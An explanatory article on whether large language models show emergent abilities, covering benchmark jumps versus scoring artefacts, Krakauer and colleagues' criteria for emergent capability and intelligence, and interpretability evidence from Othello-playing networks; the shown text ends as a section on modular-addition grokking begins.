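# Emergent capabilities and emergent intelligence in large language models

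## What do scale and emergence mean?

In physics and complexity science, emergence occurs when a system of many parts comes to behave in a way that a new, simpler description captures, making it possible to predict the behaviour without following each part. Since 2022, many artificial intelligence researchers have used the word for abilities that large language models lack at small sizes and show at larger ones. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) objected that this newer usage leaves out the simpler description, which is what makes the idea scientifically useful. They also argued that even a genuinely emergent ability would fall short of emergent intelligence.

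### Language models and scale

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. During training, an automatic procedure goes through a huge amount of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that token's probability.

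The loss measures how far off the predictions are. For language models it is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token, averaged over the text. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1, the loss for that token is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.5 it is about 0.69, and at a probability of 1 it is 0.

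Scale means the size of the training, measured in parameters, text and computation. Computation is usually counted in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. As developers increase all three together, the loss falls along a regular curve, and the formula for that curve is called a scaling law. Most scaling laws are power laws, which appear as straight lines on a graph with logarithmic axes. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare parameters, data and training time to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, because too little of one limits what the others can achieve. They also note that the loss has a floor, since text is never wholly predictable. Above that floor, the curve is regular enough for a developer to estimate the loss of a larger model before paying to train it.

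Researchers cannot tell from the loss whether the model can translate Persian or add two numbers, so they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. As models scale up, scores on a single benchmark change much less regularly than the loss does. Ganguli and colleagues compare this difference to the one between a given day's weather and the seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text changes smoothly.

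### Benchmark jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph of score against scale, performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold, then rises well above that level. The paper became the standard reference, with more than 5,500 citations according to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences. A more neutral name for the pattern in these graphs is a benchmark jump, a sharp rise in a test score between a smaller and a larger model, whatever its cause inside the network.

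The usual example of emergence is three-digit addition. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, a family of eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models 2,000 random addition problems, each preceded by fifty solved examples, and counted only exact matches as correct. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 1%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.9%, the 13-billion model 8.4%, and the 175-billion model 80.2%.

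Memorization is a poor explanation of the last figure. When the researchers searched the training text for the 2,000 addition problems, they found only 17. The search covered just two ways of writing a sum, so it could have missed others. But the model often failed to carry a 1, which also suggests that it was computing the answers rather than recalling them.

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of further cases, one of which shows why the unpredictability mattered to researchers. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same sense in two sentences. Given one solved example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected the design of the network and suggested a different kind. Google's PaLM, which kept the basic design and went up to 540 billion parameters, then scored above chance. Wei and colleagues noted that better training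 data might lower such thresholds.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the apparent jump in ability comes from the scoring rule. Suppose a model is adding numbers with a four-digit sum, such as 556 + 497 = 1053. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁴. As its accuracy on single digits rises in equal steps from 30% to 60% to 90%, its accuracy on whole answers rises from under 1% to 13% to 66%.

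One can run the calculation backwards on the GPT-3 results by taking fourth roots:

| Parameters | Whole answers right | Digits right, if the score equals *p*⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 0.9% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 54% |
| 175 billion | 80.2% | 95% |

The right-hand column is an illustration, not a measurement. Many sums of two three-digit numbers have only three digits, and Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that the assumption of independence is false. Errors presumably cluster in problems that need carrying, which would raise the share of perfect answers above *p*⁴ and make these estimates somewhat too high. Still, the right-hand column rises fairly evenly, while the middle one appears to jump. The GPT-3 family also has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold step, so these scores can't show how steep the rise was in between.

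Schaeffer and colleagues put the argument in general form by supposing that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

*L*(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^α, with *c* positive and α negative.

The probability of a correct token is then exp(−*L*(*N*)), and the probability of *k* correct tokens in a row is exp(−*k* · *L*(*N*)). Both probabilities change smoothly with *N*, but the second, plotted against the logarithm of *N*, stays close to zero for a long stretch before it climbs, and the stretch lengthens with *k*. A test with too few questions makes the curve look even flatter at first, because a very small success rate shows up as zero.

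Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea on models of the GPT-3 family, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. The answers showed the familiar jump when scored by exact match, but steady improvement when scored by how many tokens one would have to change to correct them. With a larger set of test questions, even the small models had a low but real success rate under exact matching. The researchers also reviewed the published claims for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, and found that more than 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two scoring rules. One was exact matching, and the other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question when the right option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise. Under the second rule, if a question has two options, a shift from 0.49 to 0.51 in the right option's probability moves the score from 0 to 1. Finally,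 they produced jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of any, by choosing a suitably harsh scoring rule.

The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues is strong within its scope, but less surprising than its title suggests. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching can disguise gradual gains, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they had found the loss improving while the scores were still near chance. They doubted that this explained everything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) records that the suddenness is still contested, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a tipping point that remains under continuous scoring when performance is plotted against loss. Exact matching also measures something users care about, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The largest GPT-3 can add where the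 smaller ones mostly cannot, though Schaeffer and colleagues cast doubt on whether that ability arrived suddenly and without warning.

Both sides argue only about the shape of score curves, as Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Schaeffer went further, telling Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His experiments cannot support that conclusion, because they compared ways of scoring a model's output and did not examine how the network is organised. The older idea of emergence is about a system's organisation.

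### Emergence in physics

The best-known statement of the older idea is the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Anderson accepted that everything obeys the fundamental laws of physics, but denied that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the rest of science from them. He argued that "entirely new properties appear" at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other. *Fifty years of ‘More is different’*, an anniversary piece by eight scientists, gives the example of chemistry, which is subject to the laws of physics but cannot be inferred from them. Wei and colleagues trace their notion of emergence to Anderson's essay, using the paraphrase that emergence is a qualitative change in behaviour that follows from a quantitative change in a system. Krakauer and colleagues think this paraphrase loses Anderson's point.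 They read "different" as referring to the new variables and rules that describe the larger system.

Their example is a fluid. A litre of water contains roughly 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, and a full molecular description would track the position and momentum of each. Engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe without this description. They treat the water as a continuous substance and use the equations of fluid dynamics, which involve bulk properties such as mass and pressure rather than individual molecules.

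Coarse-graining is the replacement of many detailed variables with a few summary variables, such as describing a fluid by its pressure instead of the motion of each molecule. An effective theory is a set of rules that predicts how the system behaves using only the summary variables. The summary variables screen off the details if knowing the details as well would not improve the prediction. For example, an engineer who knows a fluid's pressure and flow rate could not forecast its flow any better by also learning the position of one molecule.

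Krakauer and colleagues regard a coarse-graining that remains predictive as the minimum for any claim of emergence, and they stress how much detail it lets people ignore. Engineers, for example, can build a bridge without using quantum mechanics. Economists forecast recessions from interest rates and unemployment without tracking every household, which Krakauer and colleagues count as an effective theory, though an imperfect one.

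Anyone can coarse-grain by averaging numbers or sorting things into groups, but the predictive requirement is hard to meet. A small example shows what it takes.

### A process with four states

Imagine a process that is always in one of four states, a1, a2, b1 or b2, and that moves at random at each tick of a clock. The chance of each move depends only on the current state:

| From | To a1 | To a2 | To b1 | To b2 |
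|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| a2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| b1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| b2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The table has sixteen entries. Each row must add up to 1, so any three of its entries determine the fourth, and describing the whole table takes twelve numbers.

Now coarse-grain the process by recording only the letter, so that a1 and a2 count as group a and the other two as group b. The a-states differ in their details, but from either of them the total chance of moving to group b is 0.2. From either b-state the total chance of moving to group a is 0.3. Those two numbers are enough to predict the groups. If *x* is the probability that the process is in group a at present, then the probability at the next tick is

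0.8*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*).

A process that starts in group a has probability 0.8 of being in that group after one tick, 0.7 after two and 0.65 after three, and the probability approaches 0.6. Only the starting letter matters for these predictions, so they are the same whether the process starts in a1 or a2. The two-number rule is therefore an effective theory of the groups, but working out how often the process visits a2 in particular still requires the full table.

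The reduction in numbers is modest with four states, but if a thousand states fell into two groups in the same way, the full table would take 999,000 numbers and the effective theory would still take two.

The summary fails if the two a-states have different probabilities of moving to group b. If a1 moves to group b with probability 0.1 and a2 with probability 0.3, the average is still 0.2, but someone who knows only that the process is in group a can no longer tell the chance of leaving, because it depends on which state the process is in.

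The average also stops giving accurate forecasts after the first tick. For simplicity, suppose that the process never passes directly between a1 and a2, and that a thousand copies of it start out, half in each state. At the first tick, 50 copies leave from a1 and 150 from a2, which is 20% of the total, as the average predicts. That leaves 450 copies in a1 and 350 in a2. At the second tick, 45 and 105 of them leave, or 18.75% of the remaining copies, and at the third tick the share is about 17.5%. The share falls because copies leave a2 faster, so a copy that has stayed in group a for a while is more likely to be in a1. The same coarse-graining therefore no longer screens off the details, because to predict well a forecaster would now have to know how long the process has been in the group as well as which group it is in.

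### Emergence without a jump

None of this requires a sudden change. Suppose the two chances of leaving group a in the four-state process moved slowly together, from 0.1 and 0.3 through 0.15 and 0.25 to 0.2 and 0.2. A forecast for the next tick that used the average would be off by ten percentage points at first, then five, then one, and finally zero. The simple description gradually becomes adequate. Krakauer and colleagues say that effective theories in general require no discontinuity in the phenomena.

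Conversely, a score can jump when nothing in the system has reorganised. The fourth power in the addition example is enough to produce such a curve. Krakauer and colleagues also describe a computer program that works only once its last control loop is in place. Its performance goes from nothing to complete in one step, but this is not a sign of emergence. Berti and colleagues conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense.

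Wei and colleagues likened jumps in benchmark scores to phase transitions, which are abrupt physical changes such as water freezing. The comparison has some appeal because many phase transitions involve both a sudden change and a new organisation, but Krakauer and colleagues find it weak for language models. An experimenter can vary temperature alone, whereas the "scale" on the horizontal axis of graphs showing these jumps combines billions of interdependent parameters with a vast quantity of human writing. It is also unclear whether the models have distinct phases. Krakauer and colleagues list a rapid transition among their five conditions for emergence, but they count it only where the new organisation makes a new description possible. Evidence of such an organisation in a language model would have to come from inside the network.

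## How does an emergent capability differ from emergent intelligence?

Krakauer and colleagues would credit a language model with an emergent capability if researchers found a new, compact organisation inside it, but they would not yet call it intelligent. They define emergent intelligence as using compact internal models to solve a broad range of problems efficiently, and easily modifying those models from one problem to the next. They were responding partly to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in a 2024 lecture that digital computation "may soon be much more intelligent than us". A pocket calculator shows why they use two terms, since it is better than people at arithmetic but people don't consider it intelligent.

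It is unclear whether a journal has published Krakauer and colleagues' paper, which they posted as a preprint on 10 June 2025. A copy dated 4 September 2025 includes thanks to referees and mentions the journal in which the article appears, but doesn't name it. The preprint's record lists no journal, and Kilov (2026) still cited the paper as a preprint in *Emergence is Overrated*.

### Five conditions for emergence

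Every claim of emergence needs a predictive coarse-graining. Krakauer and colleagues list five further conditions and say that the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold.

They call the first one scaling, in which adding more parts of the same kind produces an organisation that has a new, short description. In a computer model of flocking, each simulated bird keeps a small distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays near them. With enough birds, the flock steers around obstacles together, and an observer can describe its path without following any single bird. Krakauer and colleagues see a possible parallel in a 2023 study by Angelica Chen and colleagues, in which a language model's loss dropped abruptly as the model formed an internal structure for syntax.

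Under criticality, the new organisation appears abruptly. Krakauer and colleagues' most persuasive example concerns double descent. As a neural network grows, its loss on data held back from training may fall, then rise because the network is fitting accidents of the training data, then fall again. They do not count this curve alone as emergence, because ordinary regression, which fits a line or curve to data points, can produce it too. But they also report unpublished work by Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard on a convolutional network, a type common in image processing. At the peak of the loss, the pattern of variation among the network's weights changed from exponential, where a few directions account for nearly all the variation, to scale-free, where the contributions tail off much more slowly.

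Krakauer and colleagues call this an emergent capability without qualification, though they hedge most of their other verdicts. The case looks incomplete by their own standard, because although the weights have a new organisation, the paper does not give summary variables that would predict the network's answers.

For compression, they require a shorter internal representation that the network uses to do its work better. A summary the network didn't use would explain nothing about its answers. Their tentative example is a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, which seems to have formed an internal picture of the board, though other researchers dispute how compact that picture is.

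A novel basis is a new set of elements that combine to produce everything in some domain. A screen, for instance, mixes about 16.8 million colours from red, green and blue light at 256 levels each. A system has to discover such a basis for itself to meet the condition. Krakauer and colleagues cite a model of the visual system in which connected cells maximise the information they share. The cells become filters that detect a spot of light or dark against its surroundings.

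The last condition is generalization, where a system uses abilities from one task to solve different ones. For example, groups of neurons form maps of physical space, which the brain also uses for non-spatial information. Krakauer and colleagues mention some evidence of generalization in language models, which can continue the numerical record of a changing physical system without extra training.

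Krakauer and colleagues say in their conclusion that meeting one condition on the list is enough, but their definition of generalization does not mention a compact description, which they treat elsewhere as indispensable. A system with thousands of separate tricks might therefore qualify by carrying a few of them over to new tasks. The list makes most sense if a compact description is always required and the five conditions are ways in which it can arise or prove useful.

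### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Water molecules are all alike and follow the same few laws, so when many of them form a whirlpool, the pattern can't have come from separate instructions to each molecule. Krakauer and colleagues call such systems knowledge-out, because complex structure comes out of simple parts and simple rules. Brains, economies and language models are knowledge-in systems, whose structure comes from a complex environment as learning or evolution adjusts their parts one by one.

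This limits what anyone can conclude from a model's behaviour. Training sets billions of parameters individually, so a network could give orderly answers by absorbing the order in its training text piece by piece. In the extreme case that Krakauer and colleagues describe, the network has an internal counterpart for every external detail and neither has nor needs a summary. It could still do as well on a benchmark as a network with a compact method.

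The training text adds another difficulty. Krakauer and colleagues consider three roles language might play. It could be a more or less complete, compressed description of the world. It could mirror an internal language in which people think. Or it could work like a programming language, so that training on it implicitly writes programs into the network. They have no definitive evidence for any of these. But in each case, the more knowledge the text already contains, the less remarkable it is that a model trained on it displays that knowledge.

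Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence. Krakauer and colleagues count ant colonies as an example. Each ant lays a chemical trail, and the colony as a whole gathers food efficiently. Scientists can describe both what a single ant does and what the colony does. Krakauer and colleagues argue that efficient foraging alone would not have justified calling the colony emergent.

### Adding by table and by column

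Suppose a machine adds whole numbers by looking up each answer in a table. The table needs 10⁶ entries for numbers of up to three digits (1,000 × 1,000 pairs) and 10¹² for numbers of up to six digits.

The column method children learn at school replaces the table with one step, repeated from right to left. The step takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, and gives a digit to write down and a new carry. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, however long the numbers are.

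To add 478 and 356, one starts with 8 + 6 = 14, writes 4 and carries 1. The tens give 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so one writes 3 and carries 1. The hundreds give 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, making the answer 834. The carry is a summary variable, just as pressure is for a fluid. Once the calculation reaches the hundreds, the last two digits of each number matter only through the carry, so 78 and 56 have the same effect as 99 and 01, because both pairs carry 1. If a network formed such a variable during training and used it to produce its answers, it would have an emergent capability in the strict sense.

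On three-digit sums, the table and the column method both score 100%, so the largest GPT-3 model's score of 80.2% does not show which one the model resembles more. Longer sums would reveal more. A complete table of answers for all pairs of numbers up to six digits would take up about 2 × 10¹³ bits, or half that if it ignored the order of the two numbers. A model with 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, has room for 2.8 × 10¹² bits. If it answered random six-digit sums almost perfectly without outside help, it could not be relying on a complete table.

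Behaviour can therefore support a claim of compression better than Krakauer and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't show whether the network has one rule for carrying or thousands of partial shortcuts that together cover most sums. Researchers have to examine the network's internals to find out.

Now suppose the machine has to add 2 hours 47 minutes and 3 hours 35 minutes. The unmodified column method treats this as 247 + 335 and gives 5 hours 82 minutes, but the right answer is 6 hours 22 minutes. Only the tens-of-minutes column needs to change, because it should carry at 6 instead of 10. In that column, 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, which leaves 2 and carries 1 to the hours.

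How much has to change depends on how the machine stores its method. A lookup table for times under 24 hours needs 1,440 × 1,440 new entries, or about 2.1 million. If the machine stores the column method as 200 separate facts, only 36 need new answers for the tens-of-minutes column, which uses 72 of the facts because its digits run from 0 to 5. If it stores a general rule that a column carries once its total reaches a limit, only the limit has to change, from 10 to 6. Setting the limit to 7 in a column of days would also let the machine add weeks and days.

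All of these machines add ordinary numbers perfectly, and they differ only in how much they must change to handle a new kind of problem. For Krakauer and colleagues, a machine goes from capability to intelligence when small changes, like the one from 10 to 6, let it handle a broad range of problems, not just clock times.

| | What researchers must show | In the case of addition |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark jump | A sharp rise in the score between a smaller and a larger model | GPT-3 goes from 8.4% to 80.2% |
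| Emergent capability | A newly formed, compact mechanism that produces the answers | The network works with digits and a carry |
| Emergent intelligence | Compact models that the system reuses and modifies easily, at low cost, across many problems | A new limit for carrying extends the method to clock times, and similar economies appear well beyond arithmetic |

A benchmark jump and an emergent capability can each occur without the other, but readers easily confuse them. In an otherwise clear summary of Krakauer and colleagues' paper, Kilov describes emergent capabilities as skills that "may appear suddenly with increased scale" and gives the GPT-3 addition scores as an example. The paper uses those scores to illustrate what other researchers call emergence.

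### The calculator and the mathematician

Krakauer and colleagues use the calculator to show how capability can exist without intelligence. Engineers build efficient methods into it, such as CORDIC, which computes sines and cosines through additions and shifts of digits, so its capability is engineered rather than emergent. The calculator cannot draw an analogy between two of its methods, or turn one of them into a method for something else. A gifted mathematician, they write, is often a rather poor calculator who can explain more and more with a modest set of basic ideas. They call this doing "more with less", as opposed to "more with more", which means adding a separate idea for each new problem.

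Their main example of an economical idea is the inverse square law. If a lamp sends out light with power *P* evenly in all directions, then at distance *r* the light has spread over a sphere of area 4π*r*². Its intensity is

*I* = *P*/(4π*r*²).

At twice the distance, the same light covers four times the area, so the intensity is a quarter of what it was. Nothing in this reasoning is peculiar to light, and it works equally well for sound in the open air. Gravity and the force between electric charges have the same form:

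*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² and *F* = *k* *q*₁*q*₂/*r*².

A physicist can turn the law of gravity into the law of electric force by replacing masses with charges, changing the constant, and allowing for two kinds of charge, so that the force can repel as well as attract. Much of what a student has learned about gravity also applies to electricity.

Krakauer and colleagues say that such modifications should be thoughtful as well as minimal. For example, the inverse-square law fails for sound in a room with hard walls, because the walls reflect the sound. Someone who understands why the law holds can predict this, but someone who has only memorized the formula may not.

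Ideas of this sort are also easy to pass on. Krakauer and colleagues point out that people teach mathematics by drawing a few figures or writing symbols on a page rather than by copying the connections between their neurons. They also regard everyday psychology as an effective theory, because people often predict one another successfully from beliefs and desires while knowing nothing about the brain. This is why they call human intelligence truly emergent. They cite François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) for a similar emphasis on solving problems quickly and with little effort.

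### An experiment on instruction

Krakauer and colleagues cite *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis, Minxha et al., 2024) to show that understanding can physically change a brain. Courellis, Minxha and colleagues recorded single neurons in 17 people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to monitor their seizures. Courellis (2025) describes the design in detail in *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations*.

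Patients saw one of four images at a time and pressed a left or right button. A correct press earned them 5 or 25 cents. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct button changed for all four images at once, without any on-screen cue. The task had two hidden contexts, and patients could tell which one applied only from whether their answers were right.

A patient who treated the images separately would make four mistakes after each change, one per image, even if one mistake was always enough to learn from. A patient who had realised that all the buttons change together would make only one. Over the nine changes in a ten-block session, the totals would be 36 mistakes and 9. To find out which patients were inferring, the researchers looked at what they did after the first mistake, when they saw another image for the first time since the change.

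The researchers then compared the neurons' activity in sessions with and without inference. Each of the eight combinations of image and context can be plotted as a point on a graph with hundreds of axes, one for each neuron's firing rate. The researchers call the representation of context abstract if switching contexts moves the point in much the same direction whatever the image. To test for this, they trained a simple classifier to tell the contexts apart in some of the combinations and tried it on others, where it can succeed only if the directions are similar.

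This arrangement appeared in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, during sessions where patients inferred. It was absent when patients relearned each image, and on trials that the inferring patients got wrong. In coarse-graining terms, a single context variable replaced the separate adjustments that each image would otherwise need.

Patients typically did two sessions in a row. In a break that lasted about four minutes on average, the researchers explained the hidden structure of the task. The second session used new images, so patients still had to find out by trial and error which button went with which. Twelve patients learned the basic associations well enough in both sessions for a comparison:

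| Patients | First session | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Inferred | Inferred |
| 5 | Did not infer | Inferred |
| 4 | Did not infer | Did not infer |

The hippocampus now represented context abstractly in the five who began to infer, but the researchers found no such representation in the four who never did.

Krakauer and colleagues conclude that a verbal instruction can produce in minutes a neural structure that otherwise takes laborious training, and they call the two structures identical. The data support a weaker claim, and Courellis and colleagues say only that the structures have similar geometric properties. Courellis adds that the instruction was not enough by itself, since it made no difference to four of the patients.

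Learning without instruction did not take much work either. Three patients worked out the rule during their first session, and sessions lasted about 19 minutes on average. The long training took place in an earlier experiment on monkeys. *The shape of our thoughts*, an online account of the study by its researchers, says that those recordings began only after the animals had trained extensively, and that this is why the monkey experiment could not show the structure forming. It also means that nobody has compared the speed of instructed people and monkeys at the same stage of learning. All the patients heard the explanation, so nobody can tell how many of the five would have found the rule in the second session through practice alone.

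Even so, after a few minutes of spoken instruction, the way five people's neurons represented a task changed measurably, and the change accompanied a new ability to infer. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of reorganisation in a language model. Language models follow written instructions, but a different answer is not evidence of a different internal structure. To show reorganisation, researchers would similarly have to compare the network's internal activity before and after the instruction.

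### What Krakauer and colleagues conclude

Krakauer and colleagues sort the claims about language models into three groups: sharp improvements with scale, abilities for which nobody specifically trained the model, and internal models of the world. They find the evidence for all three provocative, especially the evidence for internal models, but incomplete. To support claims in the first two groups, researchers would have to show that an ability is new and general, that it does not rest on memorized text or other shortcuts, that simpler models lack it, and that nobody could have expected it from the training data and the model's size. According to Krakauer and colleagues, nobody has conclusively shown any of these things.

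Krakauer and colleagues call emergent intelligence "as of yet, an unproven feature" of language models. This is a weaker claim than saying that the models lack it, and the missing proof may partly reflect how little anyone knows about what happens inside them. Elsewhere they are more negative, writing that there is "little reason to expect" intelligence from systems whose developers have endlessly pursued benchmark scores. They base this expectation on how developers train the models, and did not test it with experiments on a model. They also accept that a great many problems may be solvable only by brute force, and that language models could be extraordinarily useful for those.

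### Problems with the definitions

The definitions give no numerical thresholds. The column method needs 200 cases, 5,000 times fewer than the million in the table for three-digit numbers. Krakauer and colleagues don't say whether a network with 20,000 cases would still have a compact mechanism, or how many kinds of problem make up a broad range. The count also depends on how one describes the method, since the 200 facts about columns follow from a single rule with a limit of 10.

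Effective theories in other sciences have no official cut-off either, but in practice we can compare systems. If two networks add equally well, and a shorter description predicts the answers of one of them, there is more reason to think that network has a compact mechanism. The definitions are more useful for ranking systems in this way than for dividing them into intelligent and unintelligent ones. Any dividing line would also have to account for people, and Kilov objects that most human expertise would fail the test.

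Training raises a more serious difficulty. Krakauer and colleagues write that if extensive training "programs" a property into a network, one would hardly call the property emergent. They contrast engineered systems with quartz, which produces a voltage under pressure without having been designed, trained or selected to do so. If emergent properties had to arise this way, it would be hard to count human intelligence as emergent. Evolution presumably favoured ancestors who solved problems well, and children spend years at school learning procedures such as carrying in addition. Yet Krakauer and colleagues call human intelligence truly emergent and include products of evolution and learning among their examples of knowledge-in emergence.

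One solution is to consider what developers trained the network to do. A language model's basic training rewards predicting the next token and does not prescribe any method of addition. If the network came to use a carry because that improved its predictions, the developers would not have specified that mechanism. This approach keeps the idea usable for many abilities, but it would classify two networks with the same mechanism differently if developers had deliberately taught it to one of them. The paper's other definition, based on whether a compact description predicts the behaviour, would classify those two networks alike. It fits the rest of the argument better because it also covers a schoolchild's carrying.

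Krakauer and colleagues also hold models to a stricter standard than people. They say that intelligence is "clearly" a feature of human reasoning, and support this mostly with people's behaviour, such as discovering physical laws and teaching one another in a few words. But a brain is a knowledge-in system too, so behaviour alone should not settle the question for people either. The hippocampus study provides some of the missing evidence, for one simple task and a handful of patients. With language models, researchers can at least record every internal signal and alter it to see whether the answers change.

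## Do language models form compact internal models?

Berti and colleagues turn the standard set by Krakauer and colleagues into three questions about any particular ability: whether a mechanism with few variables tracks the ability, whether intervening on that mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether someone who knows the mechanism's state can predict the behaviour equally well without knowing the weights. Berti and colleagues note that nobody has applied these tests to most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue.

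The carry in column addition shows what each test adds. Suppose a researcher finds a signal inside a network that is high whenever a column of digits adds up to 10 or more. The signal tracks the carry, but later parts of the network may not use it. To find out, the researcher can switch the signal on when there is no carry and see whether the next digit of the answer goes up by 1. If it does, the network uses the signal, but the digits already added may also affect the rest of the answer by other routes. The carry screens off those digits only if there are no such routes.

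Language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a stack of layers. After every layer, each token has a list of numbers called its activations. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and groups of neurons then transform it. Researchers often search the activations with a probe, a small classifier trained separately to detect one property, such as whether an addition involves a carry.

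### A board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can alter squares some distance away, so working out the board position from a list of moves takes effort.

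Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer only on lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and the training data didn't specify which squares were neighbours, or even that there was a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time on new games, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers also trained a copy without the quarter of possible games that start with one particular move out of the four possible openings. Its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%, which shows that the network had not simply memorized games.

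They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer. A probe with an extra layer of processing got as few as 1.7% wrong. On an untrained network, this second probe got at least 25% wrong, so its accuracy on the trained network depended on what that network had learned.

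Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variables. The network represents squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the labels swap every turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for probes for black, white and empty. The new variables also make the game simpler to describe, because one rule for legal moves covers both players, whereas a description by colour needs separate rules for Black and White.

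The models' representation of the Othello board therefore passes the tracking test. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They reported that the models learned very similar board features, with up to 99% accuracy under a method that needs no labelled examples. This makes it unlikely that the representation is a quirk of one network, but it doesn't show how any of the models uses it.

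For the intervention test, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that their probe classified one square differently, for instance as black instead of white. They had to repeat the edit through several layers because later layers partly restored the original position. They then compared the legal moves in the edited position with the same number of the network's most probable moves. If there were eight legal moves, for example, they compared them with the network's top eight, and counted the illegal moves the network included and the legal ones it missed.

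| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable position (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable position (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding one vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding one vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

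Both lists have the same length, so every illegal move on the network's list takes the place of a legal one, and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at most 6% of the edited positions led to any mistake. The second row is especially impressive because no legal game can reach those positions, so they cannot have appeared in the network's training data. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit, pushing the activations in the direction their linear probe had identified.

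Screening off is harder to establish. In the game, the board screens off the history completely, because the legal moves depend only on the current position and whose turn it is. If the network worked the same way, it would have to complete the board before it could determine the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game onwards, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, increasingly so as the game went on. Late in the game few squares are empty and most of them are legal, so a cruder rule may be enough. Editing the network's internal board still worked in these endgames, with an average of 0.112 errors, which led Nanda and colleagues to suggest that several mechanisms operate side by side.

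Another question is how the network computes the board position. With only eight layers, it cannot do what a person would do, which is to start from the opening position and make up to 60 updates in succession, one after each move. Krakauer and colleagues cite a later study that described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics". On this view, many independent rules each determine the state of a small part of the board from a local pattern of moves, although a more general method might exist alongside them.

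A model could use a bag of heuristics and still form a compact representation of the board. The heuristics could be numerous and untidy but together produce a set of 64 variables that later layers use. But the whole mechanism would then take much longer to describe than the board, which weakens the case for an emergent capability.

Krakauer and colleagues also write that there was "only weak evidence" that the board representation causes the network's predictions, without giving a reason. This seems too harsh a judgment of the interventions. Researchers have changed the predictions by two different methods, and Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, repeated the linear version with near-perfect results. "Weak" more fairly describes the evidence that only the board matters to the predictions, given what happens in the endgame.

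### Adding on a circle

Modular addition is a cleaner case because researchers have worked out the network's whole method. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. A complete table would have 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of them. The network first memorized those entries and failed on the rest. Much later in training, it began to answer the unseen sums correctly.

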